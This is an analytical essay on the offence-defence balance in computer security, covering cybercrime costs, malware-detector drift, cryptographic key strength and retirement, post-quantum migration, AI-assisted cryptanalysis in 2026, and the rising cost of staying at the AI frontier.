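Line counts are a poor measure of the cost of answering each new attack. A security suite of ten million lines is 80,000 times as long as a malicious program of 125 lines, but one suite is meant to stop a very large number of different malicious programs, and a company writes it once and sells it to millions of customers. Suites also grew partly because companies bundled in other features. Adding a firewall and a spam filter makes a suite longer even if detecting viruses has become no harder.

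The attacker's 125 lines also leave out the work of finding a flaw to exploit, the computers criminals use to run an operation, and the effort of turning stolen data into money.

The number of lines of code is an unreliable guide to what software costs to write. In a keynote on software security, Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of existing software, or $1,000 a line. At that price, a 10-million-line suite would cost $10 billion to write and the average piece of malware $125,000. Cohen's 1984 test virus for one system had about 255 lines, so it would have cost about $255,000. But it took only 26 hours of computer use by people with little or no recent experience of the machine.

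Size does create one problem for the defender, because more code usually means more bugs. Datamation's *Black Hat U.S. Government Wants Your Security Research* reports Zatko's estimate that programmers introduce one to five bugs in every 1,000 lines. At that rate, a security suite of 10 million lines would contain 10,000 to 50,000 bugs. Only some would be exploitable, but each of those would give attackers a way in through the security software itself.

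### What criminals earn and what defenders spend

Money is a better measure. Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) after the British defence ministry asked for figures it could trust. An earlier report for the government had put the cost to Britain at £27 billion a year, a figure many experts did not believe.

Criminals send a lot of spam through botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely. The botnet behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If we attribute a third of that spending to this botnet, defenders spent over $120 for every dollar its owners earned.

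The same imbalance appears across the newer computer crimes. Anderson and colleagues estimate that criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars a year per citizen from them, while defence and indirect costs came to at least ten times as much. They put the worldwide costs at $3.4 billion for antivirus software, $1 billion for patching by industry and $10 billion for users cleaning up infected computers. Ordinary crime in Canada, by contrast, cost its victims $47 billion in 2003, while people spent $10 billion on protecting themselves.

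These figures compare what criminals earn with what defenders spend, so they do not measure the offence-defence balance. Criminals earn little from spam partly because the filters work, and would presumably earn much more without them. The estimates are also rough, and Anderson and colleagues are confident of little beyond the orders of magnitude.

The figures show that a small attacker can easily impose a large cost, which may have little to do with technical skill. Anderson and colleagues blame the imbalance mainly on economics and politics. Criminals and their victims are often in different countries, so local police have little reason to act, and internet companies pay for filters instead. The study puts law enforcement spending at $400 million worldwide, less than an eighth of what people spent on antivirus. Because a small number of gangs are behind many incidents, it recommends spending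 less on antivirus and firewalls and much more on catching criminals, which does not require better software than the criminals have.

Seven years later, most of the same team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Phones had replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services had moved to the cloud, but the pattern was much the same. The new computer crimes cost a typical citizen tens of cents a year, and defence against the systems that support online crime cost tens of dollars. If each round of the contest cost defenders sharply more than the last, the gap should have widened noticeably, although estimates this rough could hide a moderate increase.

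Some of the 2019 figures are now badly out of date. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by a co-author of the study, put criminals' income from ransomware at $16 million for 2015 to 2017. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has since become a far bigger business. Even then, Clayton thought victims lost several orders of magnitude more than the criminals received.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

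The argument against a permanent lead assumes that a defender who stops advancing will fail. Researchers have tested this directly for malware detectors by training a detector on files from one period and then testing it, without updates, on later files. Its performance normally falls because both malware and ordinary software change, a problem known as concept drift.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) tested three published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It scored each detector with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most of the malware and raises few false alarms. Earlier studies had often mixed apps from different years in training and testing, so a detector could learn from malware that nobody would have seen yet in real use.

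When the training and test apps came from the same mix of years, the malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, DREBIN averaged 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A third detector, which used deep learning, held up best but still averaged only 0.64. Part of the success that researchers had reported for such detectors came from unrealistic tests.

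Retraining recovers much of the loss, but someone has to label new files as harmful or harmless first. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several amounts of labelling, each month choosing the files the detector was least certain about. They also cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. The table applies that rate to their results for DREBIN.

| Share of new files labelled | Files labelled over two years | Days of work at 80 a day | Average F1 |
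|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of labelling over two years achieved more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling every app would have taken 900 days, longer than the two years in which the apps appeared, and would have improved the detector no more than labelling a quarter of them. Keeping a detector roughly current can therefore take fairly little work, but gaining the last few points of accuracy takes a lot.

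The experiment does not show whether this upkeep takes more work over time, because it fixed the share of files to be labelled each month. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained detectors may perform inconsistently from one period to the next.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) covered a much longer period in *LAMDA*, collecting over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four standard kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. On apps from those years, the detectors missed 2% to 5% of the malware. On apps from 2018 to 2025, they missed 64% to 70%, with wide variation from year to year.

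The detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of the harmless later apps, a slightly smaller share than before. With no increase in false alarms, someone using such a detector might easily conclude that it still worked, even as it let most new malware through.

The rate of decay depends on the data. Haque and colleagues found a much slower decline on an older collection of apps. The same four kinds of detector, trained on apps from 2012, scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on apps from 2013 and between 0.55 and 0.68 on apps from 2015 to 2018.

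Detectors given more information about each app still get worse over time, but more slowly. Kamol and colleagues gave detectors three kinds of information about nearly 860,000 apps: the contents of their files, their behaviour in a sandbox and the structure of their code. Using file contents alone, one of the stronger detectors scored 0.92 on apps from its training period and 0.36 on the apps furthest in time from that period. With the best combination of information, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.48.

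Companies may also be able to retrain their models less often. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) found that models retrained only when a statistical check detected a change in new malware were nearly as accurate as models retrained on every batch of files. But each batch held only 50 files, the researchers tuned the models on the test data, and the models told families of malware apart rather than malware from harmless software, so it is still unclear how much a company would save.

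Labels also arrive late. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that defenders usually learn what a file really is only after a significant delay. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus products can take about a year to reach a stable verdict, so a company that waits for reliable labels is training its detector on malware that is about a year old.

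### Why defence did not collapse

Antivirus products miss some malware, and people who stop updating them soon lose much of their protection. Yet billions of people use computers and phones every day without disaster, mostly for reasons other than antivirus companies being more capable than malware authors.

Most malware authors want to make money, which limits what they can do. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that the operator of a botnet of 20,000 computers earned at most about $190 a week. Someone with that income cannot pay for years of research into defeating the best detectors. A defender only has to stop enough of such a person's attacks to make the business unattractive. AI agents that carry out attacks could weaken this protection by lowering criminals' costs.

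Governments can pay for attacks that earn nothing, so a lack of profit does not stop them. Clayton puts the losses from two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. WannaCry used EternalBlue and shut down British hospitals. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* attributes NotPetya to a state.

A change in prices can make an attack less profitable without defenders having to become better at security than the attackers. Criminals used to break into companies' telephone exchanges and resell international calls at the companies' expense. As calls became cheaper, reselling them became less profitable. Clayton reports that losses from this kind of fraud fell from $4.96 billion a year to $3.88 billion, and that the remaining fraud mainly involved calls to premium-rate numbers.

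Shared detection spreads the cost of defence. Once a company identifies a malicious file, it can protect all its customers at little extra cost, and other companies can learn of the file through services such as VirusTotal. Anderson and colleagues valued a consumer's antivirus licence at about $10, and many people paid nothing because the software came free or with their internet subscription. Microsoft's free clean-up tool, which relied on research no individual could have afforded, removed around 500,000 botnet infections in Britain in the first half of 2010.

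Antivirus defenders usually follow attackers. A new piece of malware works until someone notices it, analyses it and distributes a way to recognise it. This doesn't help the first victims, but it helps later ones, who are the majority when malware spreads widely. Shared detection therefore needs a short lag and a society that can tolerate the damage done in the meantime, rather than a capability lead. It gives very little protection against an attacker who writes malware for a single target, because there are no later victims to benefit.

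Companies can also remove opportunities for attack by changing the platform, meaning the device and its operating system. Android's developers have gradually been rewriting sensitive parts of the system in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory-handling mistakes. Wallach reports that this substantially reduced the number of such flaws, though some remain. Once a flaw is removed, no attacker can use it, however capable. But at $1,000 a line, few organisations can afford to rewrite all their old software, and Wallach notes that the available funding is insufficient.

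iPhone users have traditionally installed apps only from Apple's store, so Apple can refuse an app or withdraw it later. Reviewers still have to detect malware, and a sufficiently clever author may get an app past them. The problem is larger on Android, where people can install apps from many sources. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates that between 6% and 19% of Android apps were malicious. Anderson and colleagues warned in 2012, however, that locked-down devices could reduce innovation and concentrate power in a few companies.

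Code signing protects programs from alteration. A developer attaches a digital signature to a program, and the operating system checks the signature before running it. If a virus of the kind Cohen described inserts itself into the program, the signature no longer matches and the system can refuse to run it, even if nobody knows the virus exists. Criminals can still steal a developer's signing key or trick people into installing a harmful program that carries a valid signature. But to alter a signed program without the key, they would have to forge the signature, and whether they can depends on the cryptography.

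## Cryptography: an advantage built into the problem, and its upkeep

Anyone can attack encryption by trying every possible key. The designer chooses how long that will take, and can make it impractical for any attacker with little extra computation. This advantage is structural, so the defender doesn't have to maintain a capability lead to keep it. But it only protects against guessing, and other attacks have made several encryption methods unsafe to use. Replacing those methods has been slow and expensive.

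### What an extra bit buys

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so adding one bit doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all, while the user only has to store and process one more bit. DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, had 56-bit keys, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Its replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) of 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits. The 72 extra bits in a 128-bit key multiply the work by 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹. A machine that could try every DES key in a day would need nearly a billion times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

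This protection loses one bit each time computing power doubles. Attackers would need 72 doublings to be as well placed against 128-bit keys as they once were against 56-bit ones, which would take 144 years if computing power doubles every two years, or 72 years if it doubles every year. AES also allows 256-bit keys, which make encryption about 40% more work because the cipher scrambles each block of data 14 times instead of 10. These longer keys add another 128 doublings, or 256 years at the slower rate.

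One premise of the argument against a permanent lead was that each advance takes more resources than the last. That premise doesn't hold for protecting a cryptographic key against guessing, because each bit added to the key takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the work of an attacker.

Public-key encryption gives the defender a smaller advantage. An attacker could break RSA, the cipher devised by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, by splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The known ways of doing that are far quicker than trying every key, so RSA needs much longer keys for the same strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where 80 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), puts RSA at about 80 bits of strength with a 1,024-bit key, 112 with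 a 2,048-bit key and 128 with a 3,072-bit key. Lengthening the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about four billion, but adding another 1,024 bits multiplies it by only about 65,000.

### Shortcuts, new machines and mistakes

All these figures assume that nobody finds a better method of attack. Confidence in that rests mainly on experts having tried for years and failed, which can mislead. Cryptographers had been studying SIKE, a candidate in a NIST contest for new encryption methods, since 2017, but in 2022 researchers broke it completely in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A longer key would have helped very little, because their method was so much faster than guessing.

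New hardware can have the same effect. A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary machine. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could quickly break RSA. It could also quickly break elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer kind of public-key encryption with shorter keys. Nobody has yet built one that large. Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share a key, would be weakened much less. The best known quantum method for guessing a key takes roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 256-bit key would still give about 128 bits of strength.

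A sound cipher can also fail through misuse, tampering or programming errors. A U-boat that sent the same message twice gave away the wiring of the Enigma's new rotor. Juniper's customers lost their protection because someone had altered the software around the cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs rely on for encryption. Programmers had made these mistakes when turning sound mathematics into code. A longer key does not stop an attacker who can exploit such a mistake.

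### From first warning to retirement

DES, MD5 and SHA-1 are once-standard methods that have failed in public. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

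| Method | First published weakness | First practical break | Retirement | Years of warning | Years from break to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997 | 2005 | 20 | 8 |
| MD5 | 1993 | 2004 | 2011 (for signatures) | 11 | 7 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2030 (planned) | 12 | 13 |

The DES cipher was eventually broken by guessing its keys. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that the keys were too short, and estimated that a $20 million machine could find one in about a day. In 1997 volunteers who pooled their computers found a DES key in a public challenge. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005. Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, became a standard in 1999 as a temporary solution, but Barker and colleagues report that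 NIST did not disallow it until 2024, 23 years after AES became available.

Researchers found a minor mathematical flaw in MD5 in 1993 and a more serious one in 1996, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced collisions. In 2008 another team used a collision to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The body that sets internet standards advised against using MD5 for signatures in 2011. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program whose makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature. Microsoft was still accepting MD5 in one part of its system, eight years after Wang's team produced collisions.

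SHA-1 shows how an early warning helps those who act on it. In 2005 researchers found that it was weaker than its designers intended, and in 2006 NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first actual collision in 2017, six years after that deadline. Many organisations took longer to move because older systems they had to communicate with supported only SHA-1. NIST now recommends moving away from it completely by the end of 2030.

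In each case the defenders had at least eleven years between the first published weakness and the first practical break. They only had to hear of the weakness and replace the method in time, not be better at mathematics than the attackers, but in all three cases many were late.

The table may overstate the defenders' advantage, because it contains only public discoveries. Governments have kept cryptanalytic techniques secret for as long as 16 years, so somebody may have had a practical attack before the date shown. SIKE was also broken with hardly any warning, although few people depended on it. Barker and colleagues consider such sudden failures rare and attribute most replacements to gradual progress in computing and research.

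### Replacing a cipher without rebuilding the system

Most early systems came with an encryption method that their designers expected to last as long as the system. Barker and colleagues propose designing for replacement instead. They define cryptographic agility as the ability to replace and adapt algorithms wherever a system uses them, from communication protocols down to chips, while keeping the system secure and running.

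An organisation has to start with an inventory, because it cannot replace encryption it does not know it has. Encryption may be in its own programs, software libraries, purchased equipment and the certificates that identify its websites. Suppliers can help by listing the cryptographic components in their products, and scanning tools can find others. The organisation then ranks these uses by the importance of the data they protect. It also has to update the inventory regularly as equipment and software change.

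Cryptographic components must be replaceable. If every program contains its own copy of a cipher, programmers have to alter every program to replace it. If the programs instead call a shared library, an administrator can change the library or its settings once. The settings can also treat old and new data differently. For example, an administrator might stop programs from encrypting new data with Triple DES but still allow them to decrypt files stored years ago.

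Hardware is much harder to change. A cipher built into a chip usually lasts as long as the chip. Many devices also check a digital signature when they start up, using a key and a program that nobody can update. Barker and colleagues advise designers of such devices to choose the most conservative method, since it must outlast the device. For old systems that nobody can safely alter, they suggest adding a separate machine in front to handle encryption.

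Two computers must agree on a cryptographic method to communicate securely. In a well-designed protocol, each sends the other a list of the methods it supports, and they use the best one that both accept. A new method can then spread gradually, without everyone having to switch on the same day. TLS, the web's main security protocol, works this way.

The last part is retiring old methods, which organisations often put off. Companies leave an old method on because switching it off may cut off customers who still need it. S/MIME, a standard for secure email, introduced AES in 2004 but made support for it compulsory only in 2010. Signatures on the certificates at the root of the internet's trust system often have to last for decades. Browsers kept supporting RC4, a flawed cipher, until the engineer Andrei Popov led an effort to end its use.

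Agility also has risks. An attacker may interfere with the negotiation between two computers so that they settle on an old, weak method that both still support. Designers therefore have to protect the negotiation as well as the messages. Each additional option also adds code, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. Barker and colleagues recommend supporting several methods but removing any that people no longer use.

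They call limited resources the most difficult obstacle to cryptographic agility. A small device may have no room for a second method, and newer methods often need more memory and send more data. Buyers therefore pay for agility years before anyone needs it, without knowing which weakness it will address.

### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Earlier transitions usually replaced one method at a time, but the threat from quantum computers requires organisations to replace every public-key method in common use. In 2024 NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Experts believe these problems are hard even for a quantum computer. Both standards run on ordinary computers, so defenders do not need quantum computers.

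The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes long, while an RSA signature of comparable strength against ordinary computers is 384 bytes. Protocols and devices with fixed limits on message size may not be able to handle the larger signatures.

A 2024 White House report estimated that moving the US government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. Spread evenly, that is about $650 million a year, a small fraction of the NSA's budget. But the estimate excludes national security systems and the costs to companies, other governments and everyone else. It also predates governments' push for a faster move.

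The deadlines are now closer. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption. The most important systems must use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the order as moving the overall deadline from 2035 to 2030, but probably means the earlier dates for important systems. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must be quantum-resistant. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029.

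Some of the work has gone quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A few browser makers and internet companies were able to make this change by updating software they already controlled.

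Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an older method. An attacker has to break both, so the connection stays safe if a quantum computer breaks the old method or a mathematician breaks the new one. Barker and colleagues point out that such hybrids complicate protocols and may require a second transition later to remove the older method.

Signatures and hardware are likely to take longer. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that buyers who accept equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace the hardware. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company, told Otto that the challenge will be greatest for critical infrastructure and other organisations that lack the money or staff to move quickly. These organisations can lose their protection even though a sound, free standard exists.

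### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and keep them until they can be decrypted. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later". As with the Soviet messages in VENONA, changing the encryption later does not protect the stored copies. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. If

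*x* + *y* > *z*,

some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a health service's records must stay secret for 10 years, and its migration to new encryption will take 8 years from the start of 2027. It will send the last records under the old encryption at the end of 2034, and these must stay secret until the end of 2044. The service is therefore safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for 18 years from the start of the migration.

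If an attack becomes possible after 15 years, at the start of 2042, an attacker who has recorded everything can read the records from the last three years of the migration while they are still sensitive. If it becomes possible after 10 years, the attacker can read records from all eight years while they are still sensitive. The service could have prevented the first exposure by finishing in five years instead of eight, but only an immediate switch would have prevented the second. If the attack comes sooner than 10 years, some of the records sent before 2027 are exposed too, and no migration can protect them.

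Nobody knows *z*, so the inequality cannot determine when a migration has to start. It does show that an organisation can be too late long before anyone builds a machine that can break its encryption. Signatures are somewhat different, because recording old traffic does not help a forger much. A defender can still prevent forgeries by replacing the signature method before an attack exists, which is one reason to migrate encryption first. But devices that will check signatures with a fixed method for twenty years need a safe method when they leave the factory.

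Mosca devised the inequality with quantum computers in mind, but it applies equally to a mathematical discovery that works on ordinary computers. In 2026 AI made such discoveries more likely.

### What AI found in 2026

In July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

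The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of strength instead of the intended 128. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

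The same model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, because the attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the same key. Aumasson, a cryptographer, thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more than its success. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck in cryptographic research.

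On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five AI models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published designs, including an electronic voting protocol that failed to prevent voters from proving how they had voted. In each case the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of a hard mathematical problem, and the mathematical problem itself was still hard. Designers of less familiar systems can therefore no longer rely much on their work escaping close scrutiny.

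In November Anthropic published a method by which a quantum computer could solve some lattice problems of the kind behind the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As the problems get larger, the work it requires grows much more slowly than anyone had thought possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed panel of cryptographers, explains why this does not break either standard. At the sizes used in practice, the method is far slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. It would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps against even the weakest versions. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks of a fixed size, whereas the method has its advantage when the blocks themselves grow.

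The panel expects others to improve the method but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. It also mentions attacks on the same kind of lattice by ordinary computers. These attacks are also slightly faster in theory, and they draw on OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Other papers Anthropic released at the same time strengthened the case for lattices with less internal structure, which make encryption bulkier.

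CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also urges NIST to standardise more varied alternatives, even if they are less efficient. This variety would limit the damage if one method failed unexpectedly.

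Two days later, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption methods already in use, but said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Neither government named the methods.

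Outsiders have tried to work out which they are. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions, including one from the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. His informed guess, based on the NSA's guidance, is that the most common elliptic-curve methods, with 256-bit keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The NSA tells operators of national security systems to remove several such methods, but Matishak and Martin note that its guidance does not call them broken, and that none were approved for those systems anyway.

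*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies made the discoveries separately in recent months, and both are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. But if two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, a third may too. Defenders of DES, MD5 and SHA-1 had more than a decade between the first warning and a practical break, but those who rely on the affected methods may have much less time.

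None of these results has forced a change to AES, ML-KEM or ML-DSA. HAWK, which never became a standard, is no longer being considered as one. The timetable has changed much more. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common kind of 256-bit elliptic-curve key when it is used by a company that issues website certificates. That is three and a half months after the public warning, whereas browsers took about twelve years to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates.

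Chrome can move this fast because it updates itself on most people's computers and website owners can get new certificates within minutes. But if a machine checks its software with an elliptic-curve key fixed in a chip, its owner may have to buy a new machine.

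## How the price of staying first grows

Maintaining a capability lead costs a defender more than lengthening an encryption key. The defender has to pay for each new advance, while its followers only have to match an existing one. The cost of the next advance can rise while the cost of matching the last one falls.

### The cost of the next advance

The best-known evidence that progress gets more expensive comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They describe the growth of a technology with a simple formula:

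growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher produces. If a technology keeps improving at the same rate while more and more people work on it, research productivity must be falling.

Bloom and colleagues' clearest example is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the annual decline in the industry's research productivity at about 6.8%. At that rate, chipmakers must double their research staff roughly every ten years to maintain the same pace. The cost has grown even faster than the number of researchers, because their pay has also gone up.

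Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady doubling is an odd standard. Chips have doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added millions of times as many transistors as the first, and it is hardly surprising that it took more people. The objection matters when deciding whether research is still worth paying for, but it is less reassuring to a defender who wants to stay a fixed number of months ahead. If attackers' tools double in power every two years, the defender's must too, however many people that takes.

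Frontier AI is getting more expensive much faster than chip research did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training the leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. The computing used to train them grows faster, at fivefold a year, but each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance than the year before. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The two estimates cover different periods, but they give no sign that the increase is slowing.

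Epoch AI's index of model capabilities suggests that companies are paying more for improvements of about the same size. Since late 2024, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year. If training costs have followed their usual trend, each 14-point gain has cost about 3.5 times as much as the one before. But a point on the index has no fixed value, so the latest 14 may be worth far more to a defender than earlier ones, for example if they enable a model to repair a program that earlier models couldn't. AI that speeds up AI research could also make each advance cheaper.

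Even small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal after a few years. The table starts from $1 billion a year.

| Growth in cost | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year | $2.4 billion | $14 billion | $80 billion |
| Threefold a year | $3 billion | $27 billion | $243 billion |
| 3.5-fold a year | $3.5 billion | $43 billion | $525 billion |

If the bill tripled every year, it would pass $2 trillion in the seventh year. Companies worldwide now invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI equipment and buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Costs can therefore triple every year for only a short time.

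The leader also has to pay early. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so a company whose costs triple every year must commit now to spending nine times as much two years from now, before it knows what the money will achieve. The US Navy likewise ordered its new bombes before anyone had made one vital part work.

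### The cost of copying the last one

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of the cost of copying 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. The study counted everything from research to setting up the factory and starting to sell. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovators estimated the cost of copying the other 14.

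Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. If a company spent $100 million and five years on a product, a typical rival that started copying it on the day it went on sale would spend $65 million and have its own version three and a half years later.

Copying costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For one in seven, copying was no cheaper than innovating, often because the innovator had know-how from years of making similar products that rivals could not learn from a patent. Patents did little to keep rivals out. Competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%, though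 by about 30% for prescription drugs.

If followers could match a rich leader at a 35% discount, the leader would need to outspend them by about half, and could do so for as long as its income allowed. But the study covered only legal copying. The criminals who used EternalBlue paid far less than 65% of what the NSA had spent, because somebody had stolen the finished tool. The study also covered followers who copied a product soon after it appeared, and those who wait can often copy it for much less.

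### From $1,000 to 46 cents

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how much developers behind the AI leader can save by waiting. For five standard tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time. They found that this cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is about six times as fast as the price of computing had fallen.

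Suppose a task costs $1,000 to run when a frontier model first manages it. If the price falls 13-fold every year, the task will cost $77 after one year, $6 after two and 46 cents after three. At that point, $1,000 would pay for about 2,200 runs. An attack that only a government would have paid for can become affordable to an ordinary criminal without any new invention.

The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors offer it too. Single examples can also be far from the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold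 fall. The average rate would have produced a fall of less than 50-fold.

These figures are for the cost of using a model, not training one. Training to a fixed level of performance also gets cheaper, but probably more slowly. In the image-classifier example from Pilz and colleagues, the training cost fell nearly fourfold a year. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training.

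Other ways of measuring show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared more than 21,000 list prices from 86 providers, adjusted for model quality, and found that prices roughly halved each year. At that rate, the $1,000 task would still cost about $112 after three years. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, and customers pay for the extra text.

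Zhu's index probably describes a typical customer better than it describes an attacker. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, and a criminal with one task in mind can look for the cheapest model that can do it. But test questions leave out much of what a real operation takes, such as checking the results and trying again after a failure, so the cost of an attack may well fall more slowly than 13-fold a year.

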